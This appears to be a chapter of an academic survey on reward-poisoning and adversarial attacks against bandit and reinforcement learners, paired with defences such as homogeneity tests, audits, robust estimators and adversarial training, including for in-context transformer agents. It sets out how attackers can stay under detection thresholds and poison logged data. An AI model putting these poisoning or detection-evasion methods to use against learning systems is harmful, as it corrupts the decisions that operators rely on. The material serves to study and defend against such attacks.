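A learner can also keep its usual algorithm and watch for signs of tampering. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2024) proposes a test of homogeneity, which checks whether all the rewards from one arm could have come from the same distribution. After each trial, the learner computes an interval around the arm's average reward so far. The interval narrows as trials accumulate. If the true average has stayed the same, all these intervals very probably contain it. The learner raises an alarm when the intervals no longer share a point.

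With ten arms, noise of 0.1 and a 5 per cent limit on false alarms over the whole run, the interval extends 0.36 on either side of the observed average after one trial and 0.056 after 100. An arm whose first reward is 0.9 should therefore have a true average of at least 0.54. But if its observed average after 100 trials is 0.4, its true average should be below 0.46. The two ranges don't overlap, so the learner raises an alarm.

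The attacks by Jun and colleagues and by Liu and Shroff lower an arm's later rewards enough to fail this test. Wang, Wang and Wang prove that the test detects any effective attack on UCB or epsilon-greedy selection, with a probability that depends on how far the first arm's rewards exceed the target's. In their simulations with UCB, the test usually caught the attack by Jun and colleagues quickly.

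An attacker has to limit the changes to pass the test, and whether the attack can still work depends on the first reward from the first arm the learner tries. If that reward exceeds the target's true average by more than the width allowed after one trial (0.36 in the example), then with high probability no attack that makes only a small total change to the rewards can both pass the test and make UCB or epsilon-greedy selection settle on the target. If the difference is smaller, Wang, Wang and Wang construct an attack that passes the test and succeeds with high probability, and its total change to the rewards still grows only with log T. They also construct some learners that randomise more heavily, against which an undetected attack almost always succeeds.

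The test is much weaker for clicks than for precise measurements. A reward that is either 0 or 1 is very noisy, and with the standard noise value of 0.5, the width after one trial is 1.8. No first reward can exceed the target's average by that much, so the theorem does not rule out any attack on a click log. The limit on false alarms also assumes that genuine rewards never change, but readers lose interest in old headlines. The paper does not specify how the learner should respond to an alarm, though it could restart its estimates.

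### Checking rewards against a trusted source

Rangi and colleagues let the learner check the true reward in rounds of its choice, through a secure channel or an audit. They prove that on the order of log T checks are enough to restore logarithmic regret, even if a late adversary can falsify every unchecked reward. They also prove that substantially fewer checks are not enough.

In the simplest version, the learner checks every reward while it explores. Once it has identified the best arm with an error probability of 1/T, it commits to that arm and ignores all later rewards, so falsifying them has no effect. The expected number of checks is on the order of the sum of log T / Δ² over the inferior arms. For the two headlines, ignoring constants, that is about 5,500 checks in a million visits and 6,400 in ten million.

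The learner must be able to keep checking until it has an answer. With a fixed number of checks B, it can't reliably detect gaps much smaller than √(K/B), and an attacker with no limit on C can make it lose about that much in every round. With two arms and 10,000 checks, the loss is about 0.014 per round, or 14,000 over a million rounds. If each check counts as one unit of regret, the total of checks and regret must be at least of order T^(2/3), or about 10,000 over a million rounds.

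A fixed number of checks can still limit the damage from an early adversary. Rangi and colleagues adapt the algorithm by Gupta and colleagues to check each arm's first trials. Afterwards, the algorithm keeps the arm's estimate close to the checked average, however extreme later rewards are. The regret due to corruption then grows with C or with T/√B, whichever is smaller. How to achieve something similar against a late adversary when C is unknown is an open question.

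### The price of robustness

Robust algorithms explore more or commit later, which lowers the learner's reward even when no attack comes. Setting the assumed budget C too high therefore makes the site show too many readers the worse headline, but setting it too low forfeits the guarantee.

The guarantees are most useful when corruption becomes rarer as the run goes on. If a constant share of traffic is fake, C grows in proportion to T, and so does the regret that corruption makes unavoidable. No learner that relies only on the rewards it sees can then guarantee that its average regret goes to zero. With 1,000 altered clicks in every million visits, the site can still find out that headline A is better, but it has to use a fixed share of its visits to make sure. An attacker who can alter 50,000 clicks per million visits can erase half of A's clicks, which makes A's records look exactly like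 those of a headline that 5 per cent of readers click.

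## Teaching a chosen policy to a reinforcement learner by changing its rewards

In a bandit problem, the attacker only has to make one arm look best. In reinforcement learning, actions affect which states the learner reaches next, so the attacker has to make a whole policy look best. A false reward in one state also changes how good the actions that led there look.

Suppose a robot starts every episode at a junction. Turning right gives a reward of 0.6 and ends the episode. Turning left leads to a room with two buttons, A and B, which give rewards of 1 and 0.2. The best policy is to turn left and press A, but an attacker wants the robot to turn left and press B. Lowering A's reward to 0.1 makes B the better button, but turning left is then worth only 0.2, so the robot learns to turn right. The attacker therefore also has to lower the reward for turning right, for example to 0.1. As in a bandit,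 the attack then requires little total change to the rewards, because once the robot has learned to turn left and press B, it receives its true reward of 0.2 and the attacker has nothing left to change.

Some target policies cannot be taught with only a small amount of reward tampering. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives a test that separates these cases from the vulnerable ones in a class of problems called linear Markov decision processes.

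### Linear Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process is the standard model of reinforcement learning. The reward and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. In the version used here, the learner goes through T episodes of H steps each. A list of d numbers, the features φ(s, a), describes taking action a in state s. The process is linear if the features determine two things in a simple way:

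- The average reward at step h is a weighted sum of the features, φ(s, a) · θₕ. The learner does not know the weights θₕ.

- The probabilities of the next state are a mixture of d fixed probability distributions, and the features give the proportions of the mixture.

Under any given policy, the expected total of present and future rewards, called the Q-value of the state and action, is therefore also a weighted sum of the features. Rewards and transitions must depend linearly on the features, but the features themselves can be complicated functions of the robot's camera images. The definition also covers small problems in which the learner keeps a separate estimate for every state and action, with one feature for each pair.

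The attacker knows the whole model, watches every step and can change any reward. A problem is attackable for a given target policy if, against every no-regret learner, some attack makes both the share of episodes in which the learner departs from that policy and the average attack cost per episode shrink to zero as T grows.

### The test for a cheap attack

The test looks for false weights θ′ₕ that the attacker could pretend are the true ones. Write π(s) for the action that the target policy takes in state s, and Q′ₕ for the Q-values that follow from the false weights if the learner keeps to the target policy afterwards. The test finds the largest number ε for which some false weights satisfy three constraints, at every step h and in every state s that the target policy can reach at that step:

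1. Q′ₕ(s, π(s)) ≥ Q′ₕ(s, a) + ε, for every other action a
2. φ(s, π(s)) · θ′ₕ = φ(s, π(s)) · θₕ
3. ‖θ′ₕ‖ ≤ √d

Constraint 1 requires the target action to look better than every alternative by at least ε. It covers only states on the target policy's own path, because a learner that follows the policy never visits the others. Constraint 2 keeps the rewards for the target actions at their true values, so the attacker doesn't alter any rewards while the learner takes those actions. Constraint 3 limits the size of the false weights, which keeps the false rewards on a similar scale to real ones and limits how much the attacker can change each reward. When there are finitely many states and actions, standard optimisation software can solve the problem efficiently, because the Q-values depend linearly on the false weights.

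Call the answer ε*. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues prove that the problem is attackable if and only if ε* is positive.

If ε* is positive, the attacker can report the rewards implied by the false weights whenever the learner leaves the target policy. As in the bandit attacks, each departure adds to the learner's regret on the false rewards, here by at least ε*. A no-regret learner therefore departs less and less often, and the attacker has to change rewards only when it does.

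If ε* is zero or negative, the proof has to show that some no-regret learner resists every attack that makes only small total changes to the rewards. It uses LSVI-UCB, a standard algorithm that fits weights to past rewards and, like UCB, adds an allowance for uncertainty. Suppose such an attack made this learner follow the target policy in nearly every episode. The genuine rewards along the target path would soon outweigh the false ones, so the learner's estimates there would be close to the truth. The learner would also have to rate every alternative lower, even with the larger allowance that rarely tried actions receive. Its estimates would then be a set of false weights that passes the test, which contradicts the assumption that none exists. The proof needs a version of LSVI-UCB that keeps its estimates closer to zero than usual, and the paper shows that this version still has no regret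 in the long run.

### Why shared features can protect a learner

In *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?*, Wang, Xu and Wang (2021) studied single-step problems and introduced the idea that some problems inherently resist attack. They call a problem intrinsically robust if no small change to its rewards can make the target look best.

Suppose a shop uses a learner to recommend one of three fruit boxes to each customer: four apples, four pears, or two of each. Each apple adds 0.2 to the average reward and each pear adds 0.1, so the boxes are worth 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6. The learner knows what is in each box and estimates the values of an apple and a pear. An attacker wants it to recommend the mixed box.

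The mixed box's features are the average of the other two boxes', so its estimated reward is the average of theirs, whatever values the learner assigns to apples and pears. Suppose the attacker lowers the apple box's reward to 0.5 and leaves the mixed box at 0.6. The learner then estimates that an apple is worth 0.125 and a pear 0.175, so it values the pear box at 0.7. If the attacker also lowers the pear box's reward, no pair of values fits all three rewards. The learner has mostly seen the mixed box at 0.6, so it still rates at least one of the other boxes at about 0.6 or more, and it keeps trying them because it has less data on them. With consistent values, the attacker can at best make all three boxes tie, so ε* is zero.

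The protection depends on the full set of options. If the shop stops selling the pear box, the attacker can pretend that an apple is worth 0.1 and a pear 0.2. The mixed box then stays at 0.6 and the apple box falls to 0.4. Wang, Xu and Wang give a similar example with three arms whose true rewards are 1, 3 and 1. Removing the third arm makes the first one a feasible target.

This protection disappears when the options are independent. If each box had its own unrelated reward, the attacker could lower the rewards of the apple and pear boxes separately, as in the attacks on ordinary bandits. Wang, Xu and Wang prove that an ordinary bandit problem is attackable for every target arm. When options share features, one false reward can distort many estimates, but the attacker must also keep the false rewards consistent across all the options.

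The same reasoning holds when actions have later consequences. Suppose the robot at the junction can also toss a coin to decide which way to turn, and its features represent the toss as half a left turn and half a right turn. The toss leads to each side half the time, so its Q-value is always the average of the Q-values of the two turns. False rewards further along either path therefore can't make the toss better than both turns.

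Intrinsic robustness depends on the learner more than the name suggests. The theorem guarantees only that one suitable learner resists the attack, and a learner has to use the structure of the problem to benefit from it. If the shop ignored the contents of the boxes and ran ordinary UCB on three separate averages, its learner would still be no-regret, but the standard bandit attack would make it recommend the mixed box.

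The result also applies to only one target policy at a time, so a robot that is safe from an attacker who wants one exact policy may still be vulnerable to an attacker who would accept a similar one. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues extend their test to an attacker who accepts any of several actions in each state, as long as all the acceptable policies visit the same states.

When the learner keeps a separate estimate for every state and action, limiting the size of each reward change can still protect it. At the junction, an attacker who can change a reward by at most 0.5 cannot bring button A's reward below 0.5. B could look better only if the attacker also raised B's reward, which would mean changing it every time the robot pressed B. Earlier work on such problems found similar thresholds, and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues recover them by replacing constraint 3 with a limit on each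 change.

### Attackers who do not know the rewards

An attacker who doesn't know the true rewards must estimate them before running the test. In the attack by Wang, Xu and Wang, the attacker first falsifies every reward to make the target arm look best, which lets the attacker observe the target's genuine rewards. The attacker then runs the test on the estimates and, if the result is positive, falsifies only the other arms' rewards.

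This attacker alters the rewards by far more in total than one who attacks an ordinary bandit. Against LinUCB, the usual version of UCB for options with shared features, the total change is of order T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. Against a method designed to withstand corruption, it is of order T^(4/5). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, those totals are about 32,000 and 63,000. Wang, Xu and Wang acknowledge that the rewards follow different distributions in the attack's two stages, so a learner that tests for changes could notice the switch.

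Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues extend the two-stage attack to linear Markov decision processes, again with a cost of order T^(3/4). Their guarantee needs many more assumptions, including a particular type of learner and a known set of states that the learner never leaves. Failing the attack's preliminary checks does not prove that a problem is robust, because a different attack might still work.

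### Testing the prediction on simulated machines

Real control problems are rarely linear in any features an engineer could write down. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues therefore used a neural network to learn features that make a simulated task approximately linear, and applied their test to the result. They trained a target policy for each of three well-known tasks by temporarily changing the task's reward. The targets were for the two-legged Half-Cheetah to run backwards, the car in Mountain-Car to climb the wrong hill, and the pendulum to stay at 90 degrees instead of upright.

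Training the network involves chance, so each run produced different features. The researchers collected 100 learned versions that the test classified as attackable and 100 that it classified as robust, and attacked each for up to 20,000 episodes.

| Task | Attack achieved its goal where the test predicted success | Attack missed its goal where the test predicted failure |
|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 91% |
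| Mountain-Car | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 93% |

They also checked whether the attacker changed the rewards less over time. This happened in all the versions that the test classified as attackable, but did not happen in 92 to 95 per cent of those classified as robust.

The test predicted the outcome well, but the learner still ended up doing what the attacker wanted in 7 to 12 per cent of the versions predicted to be robust. These errors matter most to a designer who relies on the test for safety. The check on attack cost was also rough, since it compared later costs with a straight line fitted to the first 500 steps. No finite run can show how costs behave as the number of episodes grows without limit.

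The results are harder to interpret for the tasks themselves, because the test classified the same simulated cheetah as attackable with some learned features and robust with others. The researchers also stopped some training runs early to obtain enough examples of both kinds. They state that the characterisation may give no guarantee for the original environment, which is often non-linear. They are more optimistic in their conclusion, where they call intrinsic robustness "a strong safeguard" in applied systems. The experiments support a narrower claim, that the test is useful for assessing a learner that uses one particular set of features.

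### How the exploration rate affects the damage

Before this theory existed, researchers looked for ways to protect the learner through its own settings. In *Disturbing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Corrupted Rewards*, Majadas, García and Fernández (2021) studied how the exploration rate changes the effect of false rewards. Their agent had to cross a 20-by-20 grid with obstacles and received a reward only on reaching a goal 20 to 25 steps away. Each time it reached the goal, the attacker reversed the sign of the reward with a fixed probability. The attacker had no target policy and wanted only to ruin the agent's performance.

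In one set of experiments, the agent kept its exploration rate constant, and the attacks began at episode 1,000, after the agent had learned a route.

- With 30 per cent of goal rewards reversed, performance fell sharply within a few episodes at every exploration rate. An agent that never explored lost its policy completely. Agents with low but positive rates recovered somewhat, though not to their earlier level. Agents that explored by temperature instead of epsilon-greedy selection did not recover.

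- With more than 40 per cent reversed, all the learned policies failed. Agents with exploration rates above 0.7 still reached a goal occasionally, but only because they were moving almost at random.

In the other set, the exploration rate fell steadily from 1 to 0 over 5,000 episodes, and the attacks began either immediately or after episode 1,000. The attacks that began immediately had the following results.

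- With less than 30 per cent reversed, the agent needed only a few more steps than the best route.

- With 30 to 40 per cent reversed, its policy got worse once the exploration rate had become low.

- With 50 per cent or more reversed, it was lost in every episode.

The average reward explains part of this pattern. If the attacker reverses a reward r with probability p, its average becomes (1 − 2p) × r. That is still positive at 40 per cent but zero at 50 per cent, where the agent has no reason to seek the goal. Below 50 per cent, the damage must come from runs of reversed rewards. The agent moved its estimate one eighth of the way towards each new result, so an estimate equal to the true reward turns negative after six reversals in a row. This also fits the finding that more frequent attacks needed fewer reversals in total. At 30 per cent, the attacker needed more than 1,000 reversals to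 ruin some of the policies. At 70 per cent, fewer than 400 were enough, and reversing every reward took the fewest.

Majadas and colleagues recommend a falling exploration rate when corruption is likely, but their evidence is limited. Even when attacks began at the same episode, agents with a falling rate and agents with a low constant rate were at different stages of learning. At episode 1,000, an agent with a falling rate was still exploring in 80 per cent of its steps, while one with a low constant rate was already following the route it had learned. The experiments also used only one kind of grid and one simple learning algorithm.

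### Attack and defence as a game

A defence designed for one attack may fail against another. In *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023) therefore look for the policy that does best against the strongest possible attack. Their attacker can change the environment's state or the agent's observations, actions or rewards, within set limits.

If the agent's policy is fixed, the attacker's problem is also a Markov decision process. The states record what has happened so far in the current step, the actions are the changes the attacker is permitted to make, and the reward can be the harm to the agent or the number of times the agent does what the attacker wants. The attacker can therefore find the best attack with ordinary planning methods or learn it with reinforcement learning.

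The defender has to choose a policy first, knowing that the attacker will then pick the best response to it. Economists call this a Stackelberg, or leader–follower, game. McMahan and colleagues prove that finding even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard if the attacker can change what the agent observes, so no known method solves every case efficiently. They also give a method that works backwards from the last step and runs in polynomial time when the attacker cannot change observations, the agent sees the full state, and the number of steps is fixed.

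The paper illustrates the result on a 10 by 10 grid with lava in some squares. Without attacks, the best route scored 3. The attacker could interfere only in two unmonitored corner regions. Changing the agent's moves there reduced the score to −160, and deceiving the agent about its position reduced it to −100. The defensive policy took a route between the two regions and still scored 3 under the strongest attack. This worked because a safe route existed and the defender knew where the attacker could act.

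Changing rewards alone would not affect an agent whose fixed policy depends only on its current situation. But McMahan and colleagues show that their account of attacks also covers agents that choose based on a record of the past, which can include past rewards.

### Models that learn from rewards in their context

Some neural networks learn a new task without any change to their weights. Developers train a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on many related tasks. In a new task, it chooses each action based on its context, which is the record of its previous actions and rewards. An attacker who falsifies rewards in the context can mislead the model long after training has ended.

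*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* trains a model against attackers to prepare it for poisoned rewards. The researchers gave each of 200 tasks its own attacker, which learned to reduce the model's true reward but did not try to teach it a target policy. At the same time, the model learned to infer the best action from the falsified record, with the correct answer supplied during training.

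In the main test, the model played new five-armed bandit problems for 500 rounds each. The arms' true average rewards lay between 0 and 1, and an attacker could falsify the reward in 40 per cent of rounds. The table gives total regret on the true rewards, so lower is better. Picking arms at random would give a regret of about 167.

| Learner | Attacker trained against this learner | Random shifts in rewards | No attack |
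|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with adversarial training | 24.2 | 38.7 | 13.0 |
| Same transformer without it | 59.4 | 37.2 | 11.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 94.3 | 34.2 | 8.7 |
| UCB | 88.1 | 38.1 | 16.0 |
| UCB adapted to corrupted rewards | 82.5 | 31.8 | 15.8 |

Adversarial training helped a great deal against trained attackers, including those trained against other learners. The paper suggests that the model benefits from having learned what typical tasks look like, so it can discount rewards that no such task would produce, whereas UCB has no such information. But the adversarially trained model did slightly worse than the others when an attacker shifted each arm's rewards at random, and worse than Thompson sampling when there was no attack.

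The model was also vulnerable to a kind of attacker not used in its training. When the attacker was itself a transformer that adapted to the model's past actions, regret rose to 88.1, about as high as for the ordinary algorithms. Training against adaptive attackers reduced it to 37.1, but that version had a regret of 21.3 without any attack, compared with 13.8 for the version trained against simpler attackers.

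Adversarial training also helped in tasks where actions have later consequences. In a small grid with two goals of different value, the adversarially trained model earned an average of 242 per episode under attack, compared with 144 for the model without adversarial training. Without an attack, the adversarially trained model earned 267, about 13 per cent less than the other model's 307.

The method needs a reliable source of correct actions during training. When the researchers replaced 30 per cent of the correct answers with the second-best arm, regret under attack in the bandit test rose from 24.2 to 41.2. The paper does not prove that training produces a policy that withstands every attack within the limits. It argues that the problem matters for language-model agents because outsiders can often write to the documents and tools that such agents read.

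## What the agent would have earned otherwise: regret and logged data under attack

An agent judges its choices by comparing what it earned with what it could have earned. False rewards distort this comparison. Someone who reacts to the agent's actions can also distort it, even when every reward is genuine.

Suppose a shop has a rival that copies, each day, the price the shop charged the day before. The shop's daily profit, on a scale from 0 to 1, then depends on its own price today and yesterday:

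| | High price yesterday | Low price yesterday |
|---|---|---|
| High price today | 0.6 | 0 |
| Low price today | 1.0 | 0.2 |

A shop that always charges the high price earns 0.6 a day. On any single day it could have earned 1.0 by charging the low price, because the rival's price would still have been high. But if it had charged the low price every day, the rival would have done the same, and from the second day on the shop would have earned only 0.2 a day.

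### Ordinary regret and policy regret

*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) defines a separate measure for each comparison. The reward in round t, rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ), can depend on all the agent's actions so far.

Ordinary regret keeps the other party's past behaviour fixed and changes only the agent's current action:

max over a of Σ rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, a) − Σ rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)

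Policy regret asks what would have happened if the agent had chosen a from the start, with the other party reacting to that:

max over a of Σ rₜ(a, …, a) − Σ rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)

Both sums run over all T rounds. If the agent chooses at random, both measures use expected rewards. The two measures are equal when rewards do not depend on past actions.

Over 1,000 days, a shop that always charges the high price has an ordinary regret of 400 and no policy regret. A shop that always charges the low price has no ordinary regret, but its policy regret is about 399.

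An algorithm can therefore achieve low ordinary regret by provoking a reaction that makes every option equally bad, which Arora, Dekel and Tewari describe as "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad".

### Adversaries with unlimited memory

In the simplest bad case, the first reward is 0 whatever the agent does, and all later rewards depend only on the first action. They are 0 if that action was A and 1 if it was B.

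An agent that begins with A earns nothing in 10,000 rounds. Its ordinary regret is zero, because after that first choice neither action could have earned anything, but its policy regret is 9,999. The agent can't discover its policy regret from its data, which look the same as they would if both actions had always been worthless. Further exploration doesn't help, because the agent can't take its first action again.

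Arora, Dekel and Tewari use this example to prove that no algorithm can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than T against an adversary with unlimited memory. With two actions, any algorithm picks one of them first with probability at least 1/2. An adversary who knows the algorithm can punish that action, which makes the expected policy regret at least (T − 1)/2.

They also describe an adversary designed to defeat Exp3, the bandit algorithm built for adversarial rewards. Each round, the adversary calculates how likely Exp3 is to pick each arm and sets the arm's loss to that probability. Exp3 ends up picking all the arms about equally often, so with ten arms it keeps losing about 0.1 per round. An agent that always picked the same arm would lose less and less per round, because the probability calculated for that arm would fall towards zero.

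### Holding one action for a block of rounds

Learning becomes possible if the adversary reacts only to the agent's last m actions. The rival shop has m = 1.

If the shop tests the low price on isolated days, each test earns 1.0 and the low price looks best. If it holds the low price for ten days after a period of high prices, it earns an average of (1.0 + 9 × 0.2)/10, or 0.28, per day. If it then holds the high price for ten days, it earns an average of (0 + 9 × 0.6)/10, or 0.54. The longer test correctly ranks the high price above the low one because only the first day at each price reflects the rival's reaction to the previous price.

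Arora, Dekel and Tewari turn this into a general method. They divide the T rounds into blocks of τ rounds, let an ordinary no-regret algorithm choose one action for each block, and give it only the block's average reward. After the first m rounds of a block, the adversary reacts only to the current action, so the rewards are those the agent would get by always choosing it.

If the algorithm's ordinary regret over J rounds is at most R(J), the policy regret is at most

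τ × R(T/τ) + m × T/τ + τ,

provided τ is greater than m. The first term is the cost of learning from only T/τ decisions, each of which lasts τ rounds. The second allows for m misleading rounds in every block, and the third covers an incomplete last block. Over a million rounds with m = 1 and R(J) = √J, the bound is as follows.

| Block length | Cost of learning | Misleading rounds | Total bound |
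|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,162 | 100,000 | about 103,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | about 20,000 |
| 1,000 | 31,623 | 1,000 | about 34,000 |

With the best block length, policy regret grows as T^(2/3), compared with √T for ordinary regret. The agent does not need to know the adversary's memory length m, but it has no guarantee if m exceeds the block length.

*Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) proved that no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T^(2/3) over T rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, even if the environment reacts only by imposing a fixed penalty each time the agent changes its action. In the proof, the rewards of all the arms drift up and down together by more than the gap between them, so the agent can tell which arm is better only by switching and taking the penalty.

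Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, found the rate for this problem up to a constant factor and showed that simple blocks are slightly wasteful. Gan's algorithm switches at random times within a block and gives more weight to the rewards just before and after a switch, because drift has had little time to distort that comparison. With two arms and a million rounds, the improvement is a factor of about 5.6, ignoring constants.

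Seeing the reward of every action after each round doesn't solve the problem either. Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013) prove in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* that an adversary with limited memory can still force policy regret of order T^(2/3) when losses may drift. The shop might know today's profit at both prices, but not what today's profit would have been had it charged a different price yesterday.

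In reinforcement learning, an opponent may respond differently to each of the agent's policies. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) proves that even an opponent who responds to the current policy by a fixed rule can force policy regret that grows with the number of policies. With two actions, ten states and ten steps, there are 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, far too many to try. The paper obtains policy regret of order √T if the opponent responds similarly to similar policies, because trying one policy then provides information about many others.

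*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) proves a similar rate for agents that see only part of the state. Its algorithm also holds one policy for a stretch of episodes, but it ends the stretch early if the data contradict its model of the opponent. These rates are better than T^(2/3) because the opponent's rule stays the same and the agent can learn it, whereas a bandit adversary can also change the rewards arbitrarily from round to round.

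### When both players are learning

The shop cannot keep both kinds of regret low, because low ordinary regret requires charging the low price almost every day and low policy regret requires charging the high price almost every day. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves that for some adversaries with limited memory, no sequence of actions keeps both kinds of regret low.

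They also prove that the conflict disappears when both players use stable no-regret algorithms. An algorithm is stable if changing the other player's last few moves would barely change its strategy. Exp3 is stable, but the rival shop's strategy is not, because its next move depends entirely on a single day's price. Ordinary regret assumes that the opponent would not have reacted to a different action. This is nearly correct when the opponent is stable, so low ordinary regret then implies low policy regret.

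Low policy regret does not guarantee a good outcome, however. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) uses the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both minimise ordinary regret, they end up defecting every round and earn 0.2 each time. If both play tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, they earn 0.6 each per round, although their ordinary regret grows in proportion to T. Two Exp3 learners would have low ordinary regret and low policy regret but still earn only 0.2 each, because neither could do better by always cooperating with an opponent that has learned to defect.

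Liu and colleagues therefore propose comparing the agent with strategies that respond to the history of play, not just with fixed actions. By that measure, two tit-for-tat players have low regret. This regret is harder to minimise, and keeping it low is possible only if the strategies' dependence on the distant past is limited.

### Estimating a policy's value from logged data

Designers can use off-policy evaluation to estimate what a new policy would have earned without running it. The estimate uses data gathered by another policy, called the logging policy. This is most useful in fields such as medicine, where testing a bad policy could harm people.

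The standard method gives each record a weight. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, write the estimate from N records as

V = (1/N) × Σ [π(Aᵢ | Xᵢ) / π_log(Aᵢ | Xᵢ)] × Rᵢ.

Here Xᵢ is the situation in record i, Aᵢ is the action taken and Rᵢ is the reward. The weight is the probability of that action under the new policy divided by its probability under the logging policy.

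The news site shows headline A with probability 0.95 and headline B with probability 0.05. In 10,000 visits, it shows B about 500 times and gets 25 clicks on it. To estimate the value of always showing B, the site gives each record of B a weight of 1/0.05, or 20, and each record of A a weight of 0. The estimate is 25 × 20/10,000, or 0.05, which is B's true click rate.

As in Exp3, dividing by a small probability gives each of these records more influence. An attacker who adds 25 false clicks to B's records raises B's estimate to 0.10, as high as A's. Doubling A's estimate would take about 950.

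When there are many possible actions, a single record can decide the result. Douglas and colleagues simulated a logging policy that chose evenly among 10,000 items and used its data to evaluate a policy that chose evenly among the ten best. Each record of one of those ten has a weight of 1,000, and a sample of 1,000 records contains only one such record on average. The estimate is then 1 if that record shows a success and 0 if it doesn't. When the logging policy instead concentrated on ten items that earlier, imprecise estimates had rated highly, 1,000 records gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 evenly spread ones.

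Like ordinary regret, the method also assumes that a reward depends only on the current situation and action, and it fails in the same way. If the shop charges the low price on a random 5 per cent of days, the method estimates from its records that always charging the low price would earn about 0.96 a day, but the true figure is 0.2. The records and the weights are correct, but the estimate is wrong because the rival would have reacted to the new policy.

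### How small changes to the data distort the estimates

Over a sequence of actions, the weights multiply. If a new policy always takes an action that the logging policy takes with probability 0.05, five such steps give a weight of 20⁵, or 3.2 million. Many methods also have to estimate the logging probabilities from the data, so false records can change the weights as well as the rewards.

In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods*, Lobo, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested five methods on simulated data from two medical and three control tasks. The attacker knew the data, the policy under evaluation and the method, and could make small changes to the recorded states. The table gives the resulting error as a percentage of the original estimate. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals from ten runs.

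| Task | Fitted values (BRM) | Step weights (PDIS) | Normalised step weights (CPDIS) | Normalised whole-run weights (WIS) | Weights and fitted values (WDR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer treatment | 0.9–1.0 | 9–11 | 0.5–0.6 | 0.7 | 3.4–3.7 |
| HIV treatment | 343–441 | 1.4–2.4 | 0.1–0.2 | 0–0.1 | 140–893 |
| Grid navigation | 95–98 | 97–98 | 0 | 0 | 26–27 |
| Cartpole (balancing a pole) | 0 | 4.5–41 billion | 0 | under 0.1 | 0 |
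| Mountain Car | under 0.1 | 98–100 | 47–99 | 100 | under 0.1 |

Lobo and colleagues attribute the large errors on HIV and Mountain Car to changes in only 3 to 5 per cent of the recorded states. The caption to their full results lists the share as 1.0, which by their definition would mean that every recorded state was changed, but a separate HIV test that changed 5 per cent produced errors of similar size.

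The two methods with normalised weights, WIS and CPDIS, had errors below 1 per cent on four of the five tasks. Both divide by the sum of the weights, and the researchers suggest this limits the influence of any one record. But both failed on Mountain Car, where the two methods that use fitted values were hardly affected. Normalisation would not protect the news site's estimate for B either, because 25 false clicks among 500 records double the average however the records are weighted.

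PDIS does not normalise its weights, which helps explain its enormous error on Cartpole. The researchers kept every estimated logging probability at or above 0.01, but two steps can still multiply a weight by 10,000.

More exploration in the logging policy increased some of the errors. On HIV, when the share of random actions rose from 5 to 25 per cent, the error rose from 334 to 427 per cent for BRM and from 118 to 1,489 per cent for WDR. The policy under evaluation was close to optimal, so more random actions made the data less like what that policy would have produced. The errors of WIS and CPDIS stayed below 1 per cent.

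The altered records were also hard to find. With WDR, one standard anomaly detector flagged every altered record in the cancer data, but also 26 per cent of the genuine ones. Another flagged 1 to 8 per cent of altered records across three tasks, about the same rate as for genuine records. Random changes of the same size had little effect on the estimates, so a method that tolerates ordinary errors in its data may still be easy to attack.

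Maity and Mitra (2025), in *Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data*, prove a stronger guarantee for the simpler case in which the data come from the policy being evaluated. In their setting, each reward has a small probability ε of being replaced by an attacker. They prove that the attacker can make temporal-difference learning, a standard way of estimating future rewards, settle on any values the attacker chooses. Their robust version splits past data into groups, averages each group and uses the median of the averages, so a few extreme rewards have little influence. It also limits how far any update can move the estimate. The attack then adds an error proportional to ε, and they prove that no method can avoid such an error. Their result does not cover off-policy evaluation, where a small share of the records can carry most of the weight.

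## Exploration that is distracted, deterred or fatal

An agent can fail to learn how good its options are even if nobody tampers with its task rewards. It may keep exploring something useless, hold a belief that stops it from exploring at all, or destroy itself by trying something dangerous.

### Exploration bonuses and the noisy TV

A robot that receives a reward only when it leaves a maze has nothing to learn from until it first finds the exit, and random moves may take a very long time to get it there. Designers therefore often add an exploration bonus, an internal reward for visiting what is new or hard to predict:

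total reward = task reward + β × bonus,

where β sets how much the bonus counts. One common bonus is prediction error. The agent learns a model that predicts its next observation from its current observation and action, and the bonus is the size of the model's mistake. In an unfamiliar room the predictions are poor and the bonus is high. As the model learns the room, the bonus fades and the agent moves on. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, trace the idea to work that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1991.

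Now suppose one room contains a television that shows random static. No model can predict the next picture, so the error never falls, and an agent that maximises the bonus stays in front of the screen. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. The agent may also produce the noise itself, for example with a remote control that switches to a random channel.

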